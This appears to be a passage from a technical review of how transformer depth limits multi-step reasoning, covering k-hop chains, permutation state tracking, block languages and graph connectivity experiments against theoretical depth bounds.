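The scores for long jumps understate how well the heads perform. About a quarter of the positions have no place eight hops away, but a head still has to put its attention weight somewhere. If it puts all its weight on one token at each of those positions, its eight-hop score can't exceed about 0.87, even if it is perfect everywhere else.

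The jumps get longer with depth, as in pointer doubling, but they are not all powers of two. Layer 5 has no head that attends four hops away, and several of its heads attend three or five hops away instead. The network seems to combine jumps of unequal length, which works equally well if they add up to $k$.

The last layer shows this more clearly, because its jumps depend on the hop count in the question. One head's strongest alignments for 10, 11, 12 and 13 hops are with jumps of 4, 5, 6 and 7, which always leave six hops. For 14, 15 and 16 hops, they are with jumps of 6, 7 and 8, which leave eight. A second head leaves five hops when $k$ is from 9 to 12 and seven when $k$ is from 13 to 16. We would expect this if each head jumped to a position where earlier layers had already worked out the rest of the chain.

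The three-hop head in layer 4 is harder to explain with strict doubling, because the network would have found only the place two hops away by then. The head may search from that place for the next match and then fetch the pointer stored there. A layer that does both can extend a reach of $r$ hops to $2r + 1$. If every layer from the second onward did this, networks with three, four and five layers would reach 3, 7 and 15 hops, which matches the printed formula. The search would have to ignore later matches that the causal mask doesn't hide, which is difficult in a very narrow network but possible at width 128. The errors suggest that the trained networks don't do this consistently.

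A four-layer network's attention patterns change when a chain is too long for it. On four hops, its last layer has heads that attend one, two and three hops away, with scores between 0.77 and 0.93. On 16 hops, where it gets 61% of answers wrong, no head in any layer scores above 0.46 for a jump of more than one hop. Some heads in the last layer spread their attention over several jump lengths in an alternating pattern. Sanford and colleagues suspect that this pattern comes from statistical inference about the answer rather than from pointer chasing.

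These maps are good evidence for doubling, because scores of 0.8 or 0.9 for long jumps would be very unlikely by chance. But they show only where a head reads from. The head could copy something other than a pointer, or later computation could ignore what it copies. With vectors this wide, the feed-forward part could also follow some of the hops, which attention maps would not show.

Changing the network's internal state would be a more direct test. Just before layer 6, an experimenter could replace the vector at the position eight hops away with one from a position whose next eight hops end in a different letter. If the network uses doubling, its answer should change to that letter. The experimenter would have to replace vectors at several positions at once, because other heads in layer 6 look five, seven and nine hops away. Sanford and colleagues report no intervention of this kind, and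 they call their most detailed examination of a single network and string "not conclusive".

The network might also have learned a different method in another training run. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* trained a three-layer network with one head per layer from 12 random seeds, on a simpler task that resembles one hop. It describes three competing circuits that can solve the task and tracks which one the network ends up using in each run. If one hop can be solved in several ways, 16 hops can probably be solved in many more.

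### LEGO and later experiments

Results on an earlier task had already suggested that a network can follow more steps than it has layers. Zhang and colleagues introduced the task, LEGO ("Learning Equality and Group Operations"), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022). Each input is a list of short equations, such as $b = +a$, $c = -b$, $d = -c$, $e = +d$ and $a = -1$, and the network must give the value of every variable.

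Doubling works here too, because two equations can be combined into one. In the first round, $c = -b$ and $b = +a$ give $c = -a$, while $e = +d$ and $d = -c$ give $e = -c$. In the second, combining these results gives $e = +a$, so $e$ is $-1$. Four equations therefore take two rounds.

Zhang and colleagues mostly used 12 variables and often trained the network on the values of only the first six, to see whether it would extend the method to the rest. According to Sanford and colleagues, the number of steps that these networks could learn grew faster than in proportion to depth, which is a weaker result than doubling with each added layer. LEGO differs from k-hop in that each variable has only one definition, so the network doesn't have to find the latest of several matches. Because the order of the signs doesn't matter, a network may also be able to get some answers by counting minus signs.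 *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) reports that transformers learn shortcuts on LEGO.

Later experiments on k-hop itself have mostly used short chains. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* uses the same kind of random string to compare theories, but only with one, two and three hops. Solving one hop per layer takes the same depth as doubling at these lengths, so the results can't distinguish the two methods. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) goes up to four hops, where doubling still saves only one layer. In one of its two sets of results, the fully trained networks reached 100% at every hop count. The two-hop network in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* has five layers, two more than it needs, so it can't show the minimum depth needed either.

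An informal blog post, *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer*, claims that reach doubles with each layer on another task, in which the input copies numbers between variables. The post tracks accuracy by the number of copies behind each value. Its claim agrees with the k-hop sweep but is much weaker evidence than a documented experiment.

*Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) used the longest chains. It trained networks entirely on 32-hop questions about strings of 256 letters from the same four-letter alphabet, and only the final answer counted toward the loss. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, clearly did better than shallow standard ones. This fits the prediction that long chains need more sequential computation, and more loops did not help in the same way on a counting task also tested in the paper. But this was a single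 run that compared looped networks with shallow ones instead of adding one layer at a time. Sanford and colleagues' construction would need seven layers for 32 hops, and the result doesn't show whether a trained seven-layer network would succeed where a six-layer one fails.

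## Depth sweeps on state tracking and on formal languages

The k-hop sweep used random strings, many of which are easier than the strings in the proofs. The A5 task mostly avoids this problem because random A5 strings are about as hard as any others of the same length.

Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on this task. Doubling the string length required about 4.8 more layers, which fits the prediction that depth grows logarithmically with length, but other curves would fit the results nearly as well. The networks also needed far fewer layers than the paper's construction.

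### Seven depths and four widths

One series of networks had 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 or 24 layers, all with width 512. The other had 6 layers and width 128, 256, 512 or 1,024.

Training used 100 million sequences, but the networks couldn't learn from long ones directly. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that while a network still gets the early positions wrong, the later ones add mostly noise to the training signal. They therefore started each network on strings of two symbols and repeatedly doubled the length. Their main text gives a maximum of 1,024 symbols, but their appendix gives 128 for the first runs and 512 for later ones.

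If $n$ is the last position at which the best run was still at least 95% accurate, $d$ the number of layers and $w$ the width, the fitted lines are

$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad (r^2 = 0.93)$$

for the depth series and

$$n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7 \qquad (r^2 = 0.98)$$

for the width series, where $r^2$ is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

The table compares the depth fit with two of the constructions for finite automata. The construction for standard layers takes $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers, and the tree for a simplified transformer takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$.

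| Layers | Symbols tracked, by the fit | Standard construction | Simplified tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 1 | 64 |
| 12 | 55 | 2 | 4,096 |
| 18 | 132 | 8 | 262,144 |
| 24 | 313 | 16 | about 17 million |

For 64 symbols, the fit gives 13 layers and the standard construction gives 29. The construction has a slightly lower slope, so the two would meet at about 67 million symbols. At any length likely to be used in training, the trained networks are much shallower than the construction.

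Merrill and Sabharwal emphasize the slope. Their two constructions take four and eight layers per doubling. The trained networks use 4.8 where four would be enough, and Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that the networks learned something comparable, "though perhaps slightly more wasteful than it needs to be". However, the simplified tree takes only one layer per doubling, and no theorem rules out a still lower slope, so a slope of two would have agreed with the theory just as well as 4.8.

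The line also can't continue to shorter strings, since it gives zero layers for about ten symbols. The first few layers must extend the reach faster than later ones. Six layers reach 23 symbols, an average factor of 1.7 per layer, while each layer after that adds only about 16%. Later layers may add less because the deeper networks trained less well, which would make the slope look steeper than the task requires.

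Width helped much less than depth. Each doubling of width added about seven symbols, from 9 at width 128 to 30 at width 1,024. The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width, so six layers at width 1,024 have about as many parameters as 24 layers at width 512. By the two fits, the wide network tracks 30 symbols and the deep one 313. A six-layer network would need a width of about 26,000 to track 64 symbols.

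### Other curves through the same points

The depth series rules out a network that handles a fixed number of symbols per layer. Such a network's reach would grow fourfold from 6 layers to 24, but the fitted reach grew about 13-fold.

A power law is harder to rule out. Even if all seven points lay exactly on the fitted line, a curve with $n$ growing as $d^{1.9}$ would fit them with an $r^2$ of 0.96 on logarithmic scales, and the real points scatter more than that around the fitted line. Under the power law, the required depth would grow roughly with the square root of the length instead of its logarithm. The k-hop sweep left almost the same ambiguity, between doubling and quadratic growth. A 48-layer network could settle the question for A5, since it would track about 10,000 symbols under the logarithmic fit and about 900 under the power law.

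The width series is even less conclusive because it has only four points. Merrill and Sabharwal read it as evidence that width must grow exponentially with length. But four points exactly on their line would also fit a power law with an $r^2$ of 0.97, and the required width would then grow only as $n^{1.7}$. At width 4,096, the exponential predicts a length of 45 symbols and the power law predicts 75. The theorem on width rules out polynomial growth in the limit (if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ), but we can infer little from it about strings of 9 to 30 symbols.

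Keeping only the best run at each depth could have distorted the slope, because the number of runs per depth varied from three to eight. The 24-layer networks had eight runs, but five of those used strings of at most 128 symbols and reached that limit, so only the other three could show whether 24 layers can handle longer strings. The 6-layer and 12-layer networks had five runs each. If the selection had any effect, it probably helped the shallow networks, which would make the true slope a little below 4.8. The batch size also differed between the earlier and later runs, although Merrill and Sabharwal say that this didn't seem to affect final performance.

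Because the fit describes only the best runs, someone who trained a single 12-layer network might get a much shorter reach than 55 symbols.

A smaller sweep on arithmetic formulas had a similar result. Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, trained networks of width 128 on formulas such as $(2+4) \times 3$, whose value modulo 5 determined which group of variable names could come next. With ordinary training and two seeds per depth, the networks stayed at least 95% accurate up to 3 or 4 operators with two layers, 5 with four layers, and 7 or 8 with eight. Reach therefore increased about twofold over six extra layers, compared with the 2.4-fold increase that the A5 slope would give. Three depths are too few to establish a growth law, and Kim notes that these limits apply to the trained models and do not bound what networks of that depth can do.

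### Inside the networks: trees and parity

We can't tell from a slope alone what algorithm the networks use, and Merrill and Sabharwal report no analysis of the networks' internals. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, analyzed the internals of networks trained on two closely related tasks, S5 and S3. The symbols in S5 are all 120 permutations of five objects, including the odd ones that A5 leaves out. The symbols in S3 are the six permutations of three objects.

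In theory, S5 is at least as hard as A5 because it contains A5. S3, by contrast, works like the walker on a ring, with three places instead of five, so it is solvable and a constant number of layers is enough at every length.

Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text. Li and colleagues trained it further on 900,000 sequences of 100 permutations, making 20 passes through the data. They then compared its behaviour with what several algorithms would produce, including step-by-step, constant-depth and tree-structured ones.

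Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on two strings that differed only in the first permutation and so had different final states. They then reran it on the second string, but replaced one layer's vectors at the first few positions with those from the first string. If the answer changed to that of the first string, the replaced vectors must have carried the information about the first permutation.

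In a tree, information about the first permutation moves from position 1 to positions 2, 4 and 8 over the first three layers, so the number of positions that must be replaced doubles with each layer. In a network that worked one step at a time, that number would grow by one with each layer.

On both S3 and S5, this number grew roughly exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify the current state from the vectors at each layer. The share of states the probes identified correctly also rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer. A 12-layer network that applied one permutation per layer would have applied only about 12 of the 100 permutations.

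The attention maps also fit a tree, since the strongest connections link positions that are further and further apart in later layers. The pattern is messy, with redundant and crossing links. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap because the network has to output an answer at every position.

The S3 result is the most surprising given the theory. Li and colleagues found no sign that the trained networks used a constant-depth method, even though one exists for S3. The networks composed permutations in a tree on both the solvable task and the non-solvable one. If this is typical, the distinction between solvable and non-solvable automata may matter much less for what networks learn than for what they can express. A depth sweep on S3 might well show the required depth growing with input length, although in theory it doesn't have to.

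Some of the networks used a partial shortcut based on parity. Every permutation is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and the parity of the state depends only on how many odd permutations have occurred. In these networks, some heads in the early layers attend mainly to the odd permutations. The strongest such head gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested on S3, and at 84% on S5. In the networks without this shortcut, no head did so at more than 6% of the lengths.

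Parity rules out half of the possible states. On S3 it leaves three of the six, and probes in the early layers of these networks put about a third of their probability on the correct state. The network then computes which of the remaining states is correct in a tree. Li and colleagues confirmed this by patching pairs of strings whose final states had the same parity, which gave a pattern like that of an ordinary tree.

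Networks with the parity shortcut usually generalized worse. Their accuracy on the exact state fell below 98% at a shorter length than their accuracy on parity did, while in the pure tree networks both fell below 98% at the same length. All the networks were accurate up to some length, usually close to the length of their training strings, and then failed abruptly.

The method a network learned depended largely on chance, and changing only the order of the training data could switch it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to learn the pure tree if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity method otherwise. Model size made little difference. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome by training a network on parity first, which led it to the parity method, or by pretraining it on artificial documents with a topic structure, which led it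 to the pure tree.

None of this applies directly to the A5 networks. All 60 permutations in A5 are even, so parity carries no information. This makes a plain tree more likely in Merrill and Sabharwal's networks, but those networks could have learned some other heuristic that nobody has looked for. Li and colleagues also warn that their tests can rule out a tree but can't confirm one, because a network that passes might still be doing something more complicated. "Roughly exponentially" also doesn't mean that each layer exactly doubles the reach.

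Li and colleagues' results show that networks can learn to track more permutations than the A5 fit predicts for their depth. The fit predicts that 12 layers can track 55 permutations and that tracking 100 takes 16 layers. Their 12-layer networks generally stayed accurate to close to 100, on a task at least as hard and with a stricter cutoff. Pythia-160M is wider than the A5 networks (768 instead of 512), but according to the width fit, this adds only about four symbols. The pretraining or the different training procedure probably explains most of the difference.

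A worse training procedure can completely hide the benefit of depth. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports that fixed-depth transformers failed on S5 even at the lengths they were trained on, after 20,000 steps with five seeds. A looped transformer that ran once per symbol also made errors, although it was deep enough to apply the permutations one at a time. The paper promotes a competing method, so these baselines may have been tuned less carefully than Merrill and Sabharwal's.

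### One layer per block

Yang and colleagues tested a different kind of prediction, in which the required depth grows linearly. Their hierarchy theorem concerns strings of alternating blocks of $a$'s and $b$'s, and $L_k$ is the set of these strings with exactly $k$ blocks, starting with $a$. Every string in the experiment belonged to $L_k$, and at each position the network had to report whether the string had reached its last block. For *aabba* in $L_3$, the correct answers are no, no, no, no, yes. In theory, the minimum depth for $k$ blocks is $k - 2$ layers.

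For each number of blocks from 3 to 12, the training set had 800 strings of 201 to 250 symbols, with the letter changing at random positions. The experiment covered networks with 1 to 10 layers, two widths and two learning rates. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every position.

| Blocks | Predicted layers | Two layers fewer | One layer fewer | Predicted depth | One layer more |
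|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 22 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 51 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 37 | 100 | 98 |
| 7 | 5 | 20 | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 6 | 52 | 75 | 95 | 100 |
| 9 | 7 | 29 | 66 | 95 | 99 |
| 10 | 8 | 49 | 77 | 96 | 96 |
| 11 | 9 | 46 | 31 | 96 | 89 |
| 12 | 10 | 30 | 27 | 62 | – |

The numbers are percentages of strings. With a cutoff of 95%, success begins at exactly the predicted depth for 3 to 11 blocks. The match is much closer than in the k-hop and A5 sweeps because the theory here predicts the number of layers, not just its growth rate.

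The results match the predicted depth less closely as the number of blocks grows. With an accuracy cutoff of 99%, 8 and 9 blocks would each take one layer more than predicted, and no network would pass at 10 or more blocks. The drop in accuracy just below the predicted depth also shrinks, from 78 points at 4 blocks to 19 at 10. At 12 blocks, networks of the predicted depth reach only 62%. A solution exists at that depth, so training failed to find it. Yang and colleagues mention width, data diversity and the training dynamics of deeper networks as possible factors. The training set of 800 strings is also small for a 10-layer network.

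The shallower networks may have been closer to correct than the table suggests. A network that made independent errors at only 0.3% of the positions would still get about half of the strings wrong, because one error is enough to make a string wrong. A network could also do fairly well by estimating. All the training strings had similar lengths, so a rough count of the symbols read is often enough to guess whether the last block has begun.

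A one-layer network is certain to fail on four blocks because a single layer can't distinguish *aabb*, which is still in its second block, from *abab*, which has reached its fourth. For deeper networks, the proof guarantees an error only on sufficiently long strings, which at this width could be far longer than 400 symbols. Their failures at these lengths are therefore an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't strictly imply.

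Yang and colleagues also tested the networks on longer strings, in groups of up to 300, 350 and 400 symbols. In most cases where the theory predicts success, the networks still got every string right. Yang and colleagues describe this as generalizing to up to double the training length, but 400 symbols is double the length of only the shortest training strings and 1.6 times that of the longest. Even so, the networks stayed accurate well past their training lengths, while those of Li and colleagues usually failed soon after theirs.

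The difficulty of the tasks may explain this difference. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems by difficulty into four levels. The block languages are in the easiest level, which corresponds to programs whose variables never change once set. S3 is in the third level, and S5 and A5 are in the hardest. The paper proves that the class of problems on which transformers are thought to generalize to longer inputs excludes some problems in the second level.

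The close match between theory and experiment also depends on leaving out position encodings, which most language models have. If a network can use them to fetch the preceding symbol, two layers are enough for any fixed number of blocks. Yang and colleagues have a separate hierarchy for networks with position encodings, but they didn't test it because they expect shallower networks to fail only on extremely long strings.

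## Graph connectivity: an exact depth limit and the effect of training data

For graph connectivity, theory also predicts an exact number of layers for a simplified kind of transformer. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved that such a network with $L$ layers can find every connection in graphs of diameter up to $3^L$, and that no choice of non-negative weights can do better. The networks they trained found connections only up to the predicted distances. However, two-layer networks trained on ordinary random graphs also learned to rely on a shortcut, which judges whether two nodes are connected by how many neighbours they have. These networks failed on simple graphs that two layers are enough to solve.

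### Why the reach triples with each layer

The input has one token per node. The token for node $i$ is row $i$ of the graph's adjacency matrix $A$, and this row has a 1 in the columns for $i$ and its neighbours. The network has no causal mask and must decide for every pair of nodes whether a path joins them.

The theorems are about a "disentangled" transformer, which has no feed-forward part. In place of softmax it uses ReLU, a function that turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each layer appends its result to the nodes' vectors instead of adding it, so the network never overwrites anything. If $h_\ell$ is the table of all the vectors after layer $\ell$, then

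$$h_0 = [I,\, A], \qquad h_\ell = \left[h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(h_{\ell-1} W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^\top\right) h_{\ell-1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes, $I$ is the identity matrix and $W_\ell$ contains the layer's weights. The vectors double in width at every layer. For a graph of 64 nodes, they grow from 128 numbers to 1,024 over three layers. At the end, the network adds up the $n \times n$ blocks of the table, and a positive total for $i$ and $j$ means "connected".

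The reach triples because the previous table appears three times in the formula, as queries, keys and values. The entry for $i$ and $j$ in the matrix power $A^t$ is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most $t$ edges apart. If $W_\ell$ is the identity, the first layer multiplies three tables that contain $A$, so its result contains $A^3$. The second layer multiplies three tables that contain $A^3$, which gives $A^9$.

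On a path of ten nodes, numbered 1 to 10, the vectors have positive entries for these nodes:

| | Node 1 | Node 4 | Node 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–8 |
| After layer 1 | 1–4 | 1–7 | 4–10 |
| After layer 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 1–10 |

In the first layer, node 1 attends to node 3 because both vectors have an entry for node 2. It then copies node 3's vector, which includes node 4. In the second layer, the vectors of nodes 1 and 7 overlap at node 4, so node 1 copies node 7's vector and reaches node 10, the farthest node it can reach in two layers.

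Pointer doubling joins two jumps per layer, but here each layer joins three stretches of the path. The overlap between two vectors covers two of them, and copying adds the third. This works because the edges have no direction, so node 7's vector covers nodes on both sides of it.

Two layers are therefore enough for graphs of diameter 9, while Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses 26. Unlike their fixed-width network, the two-layer network uses vectors with more entries than the graph has nodes.

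### Why no non-negative weights reach further

For any non-negative weights, there is a graph of diameter $3^L + 1$ on which the $L$-layer network makes a mistake. The proof needs at least $(7/3) \cdot 3^L + 2$ nodes, which is 9 for one layer, 23 for two and 65 for three.

Suppose a two-layer network gives a positive attention score to two nodes in separate parts of some graph. With non-negative weights, nothing later in the network can cancel this mistake. Each positive entry in a layer depends on at most three positive entries in the layer before, so we can trace the mistake back to at most 12 nodes. We can keep those nodes and the edges the mistake depends on, and join 11 other nodes into a path with ten edges. The new graph has diameter 10, and the network still makes the mistake.

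Now suppose the network never gives a positive score to two nodes in separate parts of a graph. Node $i$ can then attend to node $k$ only if both vectors have an entry for some common node. Otherwise, the same weights would give $i$ and $k$ a positive score in another graph, where they are in separate parts. If every vector covers only nodes up to $r$ edges away, $i$ and $k$ are at most $2r$ edges apart, and $k$'s vector covers nodes at most $r$ edges from $k$. Each layer can therefore at most triple the reach, so a network with $L$ layers misses any pair of nodes $3^L + 1$ edges apart.

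Standard transformers of this width have no such limit in principle, because powerful enough feed-forward parts could do much of the computation. Experiments must therefore test whether trained standard networks stop at $3^L$.

### Where trained networks stop

Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer disentangled network on random graphs of 24 nodes and a three-layer one on random graphs of 64 nodes. In these graphs, every possible edge appears independently with the same probability. Each network trained on a billion graphs and saw each of them once. (The paper's appendix gives 20 nodes for the two-layer network, which would be slightly fewer than the proof needs.)

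The networks were more than 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 and 27 edges apart, respectively, and unreliable on pairs farther apart. The limits held even though the trained weights could be negative, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Long paths are rare in random graphs, so too few training examples could also explain the failures beyond the limit. But the three-layer network handled pairs 27 edges apart, which are nearly as rare in a random graph of 64 nodes as pairs 28 edges apart. The sharp drop after 27 edges is therefore better evidence for the predicted limit than the failures alone.

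A two-layer standard transformer with feed-forward layers and width 512, but still with ReLU instead of softmax in its attention, also had a limit of 9 edges on graphs of 20 nodes. A graph of this size has only 190 possible edges, so a single vector could describe the whole graph. The theorem doesn't explain this limit, but the result suggests that the network learned a similar method.

The two disentangled networks differed in both depth and the size of their training graphs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of depth. The check on a standard transformer used only one depth. A three-layer standard transformer whose reach stopped at 27 edges would be much stronger evidence that reach triples with each layer in standard transformers too.

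### Failure on two chains and two cliques

The two-layer standard network was trained on 20-node graphs with an edge probability of 0.08. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, even though a graph counted as wrong if the network got any pair of nodes wrong.

Ye and colleagues then tested it on two separate ten-node chains, and on two separate ten-node cliques (groups of nodes that are all directly connected to each other). Accuracy fell to nearly zero on both. Connected nodes are at most nine edges apart in the chains and one edge apart in the cliques, so two layers should be enough. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding more layers helped.

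The trained weights help explain these failures. The names of the nodes are arbitrary, so renaming them should only rename the answers. If every layer of a disentangled network with non-negative weights has this symmetry, each $n \times n$ block of its weights must have the form $aI + bJ$, where $J$ is a matrix of ones. Trained networks came close to this form without being forced into it. In the first layer, the part of the attention score that comes from the edges is then

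$$s_{ik} = a \cdot (\text{neighbours that } i \text{ and } k \text{ share}) + b \cdot (\text{degree of } i) \times (\text{degree of } k).$$

A node's degree is its number of neighbours, and here each node counts as its own neighbour. The first term leads to the matrix powers, while the second does not take into account which nodes are neighbours of each other.

The degree term can't separate the two halves of either graph. In two cliques of ten, every node has degree 10, so the product of degrees is 100 for any pair, even though two nodes in the same clique share ten neighbours and two nodes in different cliques share none. In the chains, the inner nodes all have degree 3, so the product for any two of them is 9, whether or not they are in the same chain.

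In typical random graphs, degree is a better predictor of connectivity, because nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large component. A network that uses matrix powers for most pairs and degrees for the rest can be very accurate on the graphs it trained on.

### Which graphs strengthen the degree part

To see how the training data affect the mixture, Ye and colleagues calculated how one graph changes the degree part. The push is proportional to

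$$\sum_{\text{unconnected pairs}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected pairs}} \frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\, D_{ij}.$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is how much a slightly larger degree part would raise the network's score for the pair, and $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability the network assigns to the pair being connected. Training weakens the degree part when the expression is positive and strengthens it when the expression is negative.

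The fraction gives a connected pair with $\phi = 0.99$ a weight of about 0.01, and one with $\phi = 0.01$ a weight of 99. Nearby pairs therefore have almost no influence once the matrix part handles them. Pairs more than $3^L$ edges apart keep a large influence, because the matrix part can't reach them and only the degree part can raise their scores.

Training therefore has two phases. At first, $\phi$ is low for all connected pairs, so both parts grow. In a one-layer run on graphs of eight nodes, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. In the second phase, the outcome depends on the data. Disconnected graphs within the limit mostly penalize the degree part for joining separate components. Connected graphs beyond the limit strengthen it, because they have no unconnected pairs to penalize it.

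The theorem about the end of training shows that the degree part must be zero wherever training settles, but only if the penalty outweighs the reward there, on average over the training graphs. Whether it does depends on the trained network as well as the data. The proof also assumes non-negative weights and a modified form of gradient descent, which the experiments did not use.

Connected graphs beyond the limit are also rare in the 20-node training data, so the theorem about them doesn't cover most of the graphs that the network trained on. At an edge probability of 0.08, about 98% of 20-node graphs are disconnected because at least one node has no neighbours. The formula can still account for the failure, since a few distant pairs in one large component can outweigh many unconnected pairs.

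### Removing the graphs beyond the limit

If distant pairs strengthen the degree part, removing them from the training data should weaken it. Ye and colleagues first tested this with one-layer disentangled networks, whose limit is three edges. They trained them on 4,096 random graphs of eight nodes. When they kept only graphs of diameter up to 3, the matrix part's share of the squared weights rose to nearly 100%.

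They also compared caps on the diameter by testing the network on pairs of short chains. With a cap of 2, the network handled chains of length 2 but not length 3. With a cap of 4, it struggled at both lengths. A cap of 3 worked best overall, so the network seems to need training graphs at its limit but few beyond it.

A few graphs beyond the limit did little harm. In runs that mixed the two kinds of graph, networks still had perfect accuracy on two chains as long as the matrix part made up more than about 90% of the squared weights.

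The same approach worked for the two-layer standard transformer. After training only on 20-node graphs of diameter up to 9, it handled the two chains of ten nodes and did better on the two cliques. The network and its depth were unchanged, so the original failure was a failure of learning. Success on these two families does not prove that the network is right on every graph within its limit.

It is harder to explain why adding layers didn't fix the failures. No 20-node graph has a diameter above 19, so every training graph is within a three-layer network's limit of 27. By the same reasoning, training should favour the matrix part even without filtering. Ye and colleagues point out that networks also need training graphs whose diameter equals their limit, and no 20-node graph has diameter 27. This could explain errors on long chains, but it doesn't explain errors on cliques well, because every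 connected pair there is one edge apart. Something else about training must have favoured the shortcut, at least in the deeper networks.

### Learning to search a directed graph

In another set of experiments, networks needed more long paths in their training data. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave a network a directed graph without cycles, a start node and a goal node. The network had to name the next node on a path to the goal. The researchers measured difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps a search from the start must take to find the right branch.

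The main networks had six layers and no causal mask, and were trained on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes. In simple random graphs, lookahead was usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. A network trained on these was inaccurate even at a lookahead of 5. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a "balanced" training set with equal numbers of examples at every lookahead up to 20. They also gave its graphs long wrong branches and extra edges so that shortcuts would not work. A network trained on this set was almost perfect on all the test sets.

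This is consistent with the benefit of removing long paths. If reach doubles with each layer, six layers are enough for 64 steps, so even a lookahead of 20 is well within the limit. When the search network was trained only on lookaheads up to 12, it could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. The one-layer connectivity networks likewise failed on longer chains when their training data stopped short of the limit.

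Saparov and colleagues also examined how the trained networks found their answers. For each input, they changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to find out what information each important weight depended on. They could reconstruct how information reached the output by linking these weights from layer to layer.

They found that the vector at each node stores a set of nodes that the node can reach. In each layer, a node copies the set stored at a node on the edge of its own set and merges the two, which can double its reach. They tested 2,000 inputs, and this method accounted for almost all of those given to the successful networks. They did not find the method when they applied the same analysis to an untrained network. Because the analysis intervenes on the network, it is stronger evidence than the attention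 maps from the k-hop experiments, but the networks may also have used other heuristics on some inputs.

The reach here doubles instead of tripling because the edges are directed. On a directed path, node 7's set contains only later nodes, so it doesn't overlap with the set of nodes 1 to 4. Tripling would require each node to also store the nodes that can reach it.

The trained networks often merged sets smaller than the largest available. Full doubling was largely unnecessary because the networks had more layers than they needed. This is a general problem with looking for a predicted algorithm in a network with spare layers.

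The share of eight-layer networks that learned the task within 236 million examples fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, with 14 random seeds tested per graph size. Eight layers can cover 256 steps if each layer doubles the reach, so depth should not have been the obstacle. Making the vectors wider didn't help on graphs of up to 31 nodes. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to fix the problem, but in these tests they increased the width and not the number of layers.

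They also let the network search one step at a time, as in depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end before going back. Three layers were then enough at every graph size tested, though larger graphs still took more training. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why so few layers can be enough. For dense graphs of $N$ nodes, it proves that a one-layer transformer needs size (heads times width times precision) of order $N^2$ to choose each next step, while a two-layer transformer needs only order $N \log N$. Each further layer doubles how far the network can look ahead before each move.

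The paper also proves that training can find the two-layer method. But the proof fixes the first layer in advance and uses a specially designed sequence of training graphs, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would succeed.

### Using width instead of depth

All the connectivity networks above had vectors longer than the number of nodes. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) showed that depth can matter much less at such widths. Its networks also use rows of the edge table as tokens, but their feed-forward parts can compute any function.

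With width proportional to $n$, two layers can solve the one-versus-two-cycle problem, which the logarithmic depth lower bounds for narrow networks are based on. The graph has only $n$ edges, so they all fit in one vector. Yehudai and colleagues comment that those bounds no longer hold with even a slight increase in width.

A general graph can have about $n^2/2$ edges, too many to fit in one such vector. For this case, they sketch a method that compresses each row with random projections before gathering the rows. The method decides connectivity with high probability, using a constant number of layers and a width that grows only slightly faster than $n$.

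The limit of $3^L$ therefore depends on leaving out the feed-forward parts, or at least on how the network learns to use them. A standard two-layer network that can only connect nodes up to nine edges apart is much less capable than theory allows at its width.

Other graph tasks are harder for shallow networks of this width. If the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture holds, checking whether a list of path fragments forms a single closed tour that uses every edge once takes order $\log n$ layers, even when the width is almost $n^2$. Narrow networks can need depth that grows faster than a logarithm. Detecting whether any two nodes in a directed graph have edges in both directions requires the product of width, precision, heads and layers to be at least of order $n$. This bound does not depend on a conjecture, but it applies only when the tokens are rows of the edge table.

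To compare depth and width, Yehudai and colleagues trained networks with about 100,000 parameters each to decide whether a whole graph was connected. The networks ranged from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40, and the graphs had 50 or 100 nodes. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy was about the same for every combination of depth and width, but the shallow networks trained and ran much faster.

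This is weak evidence about how many layers connectivity needs, because width fell as depth rose. The graphs may also have been easy. In ordinary random graphs with enough edges for connectivity to be in doubt, a disconnected graph usually has a node with no neighbours, which one layer can detect without following any path. Long chains, with or without a break in the middle, would better test whether a shallow network can trace connections.

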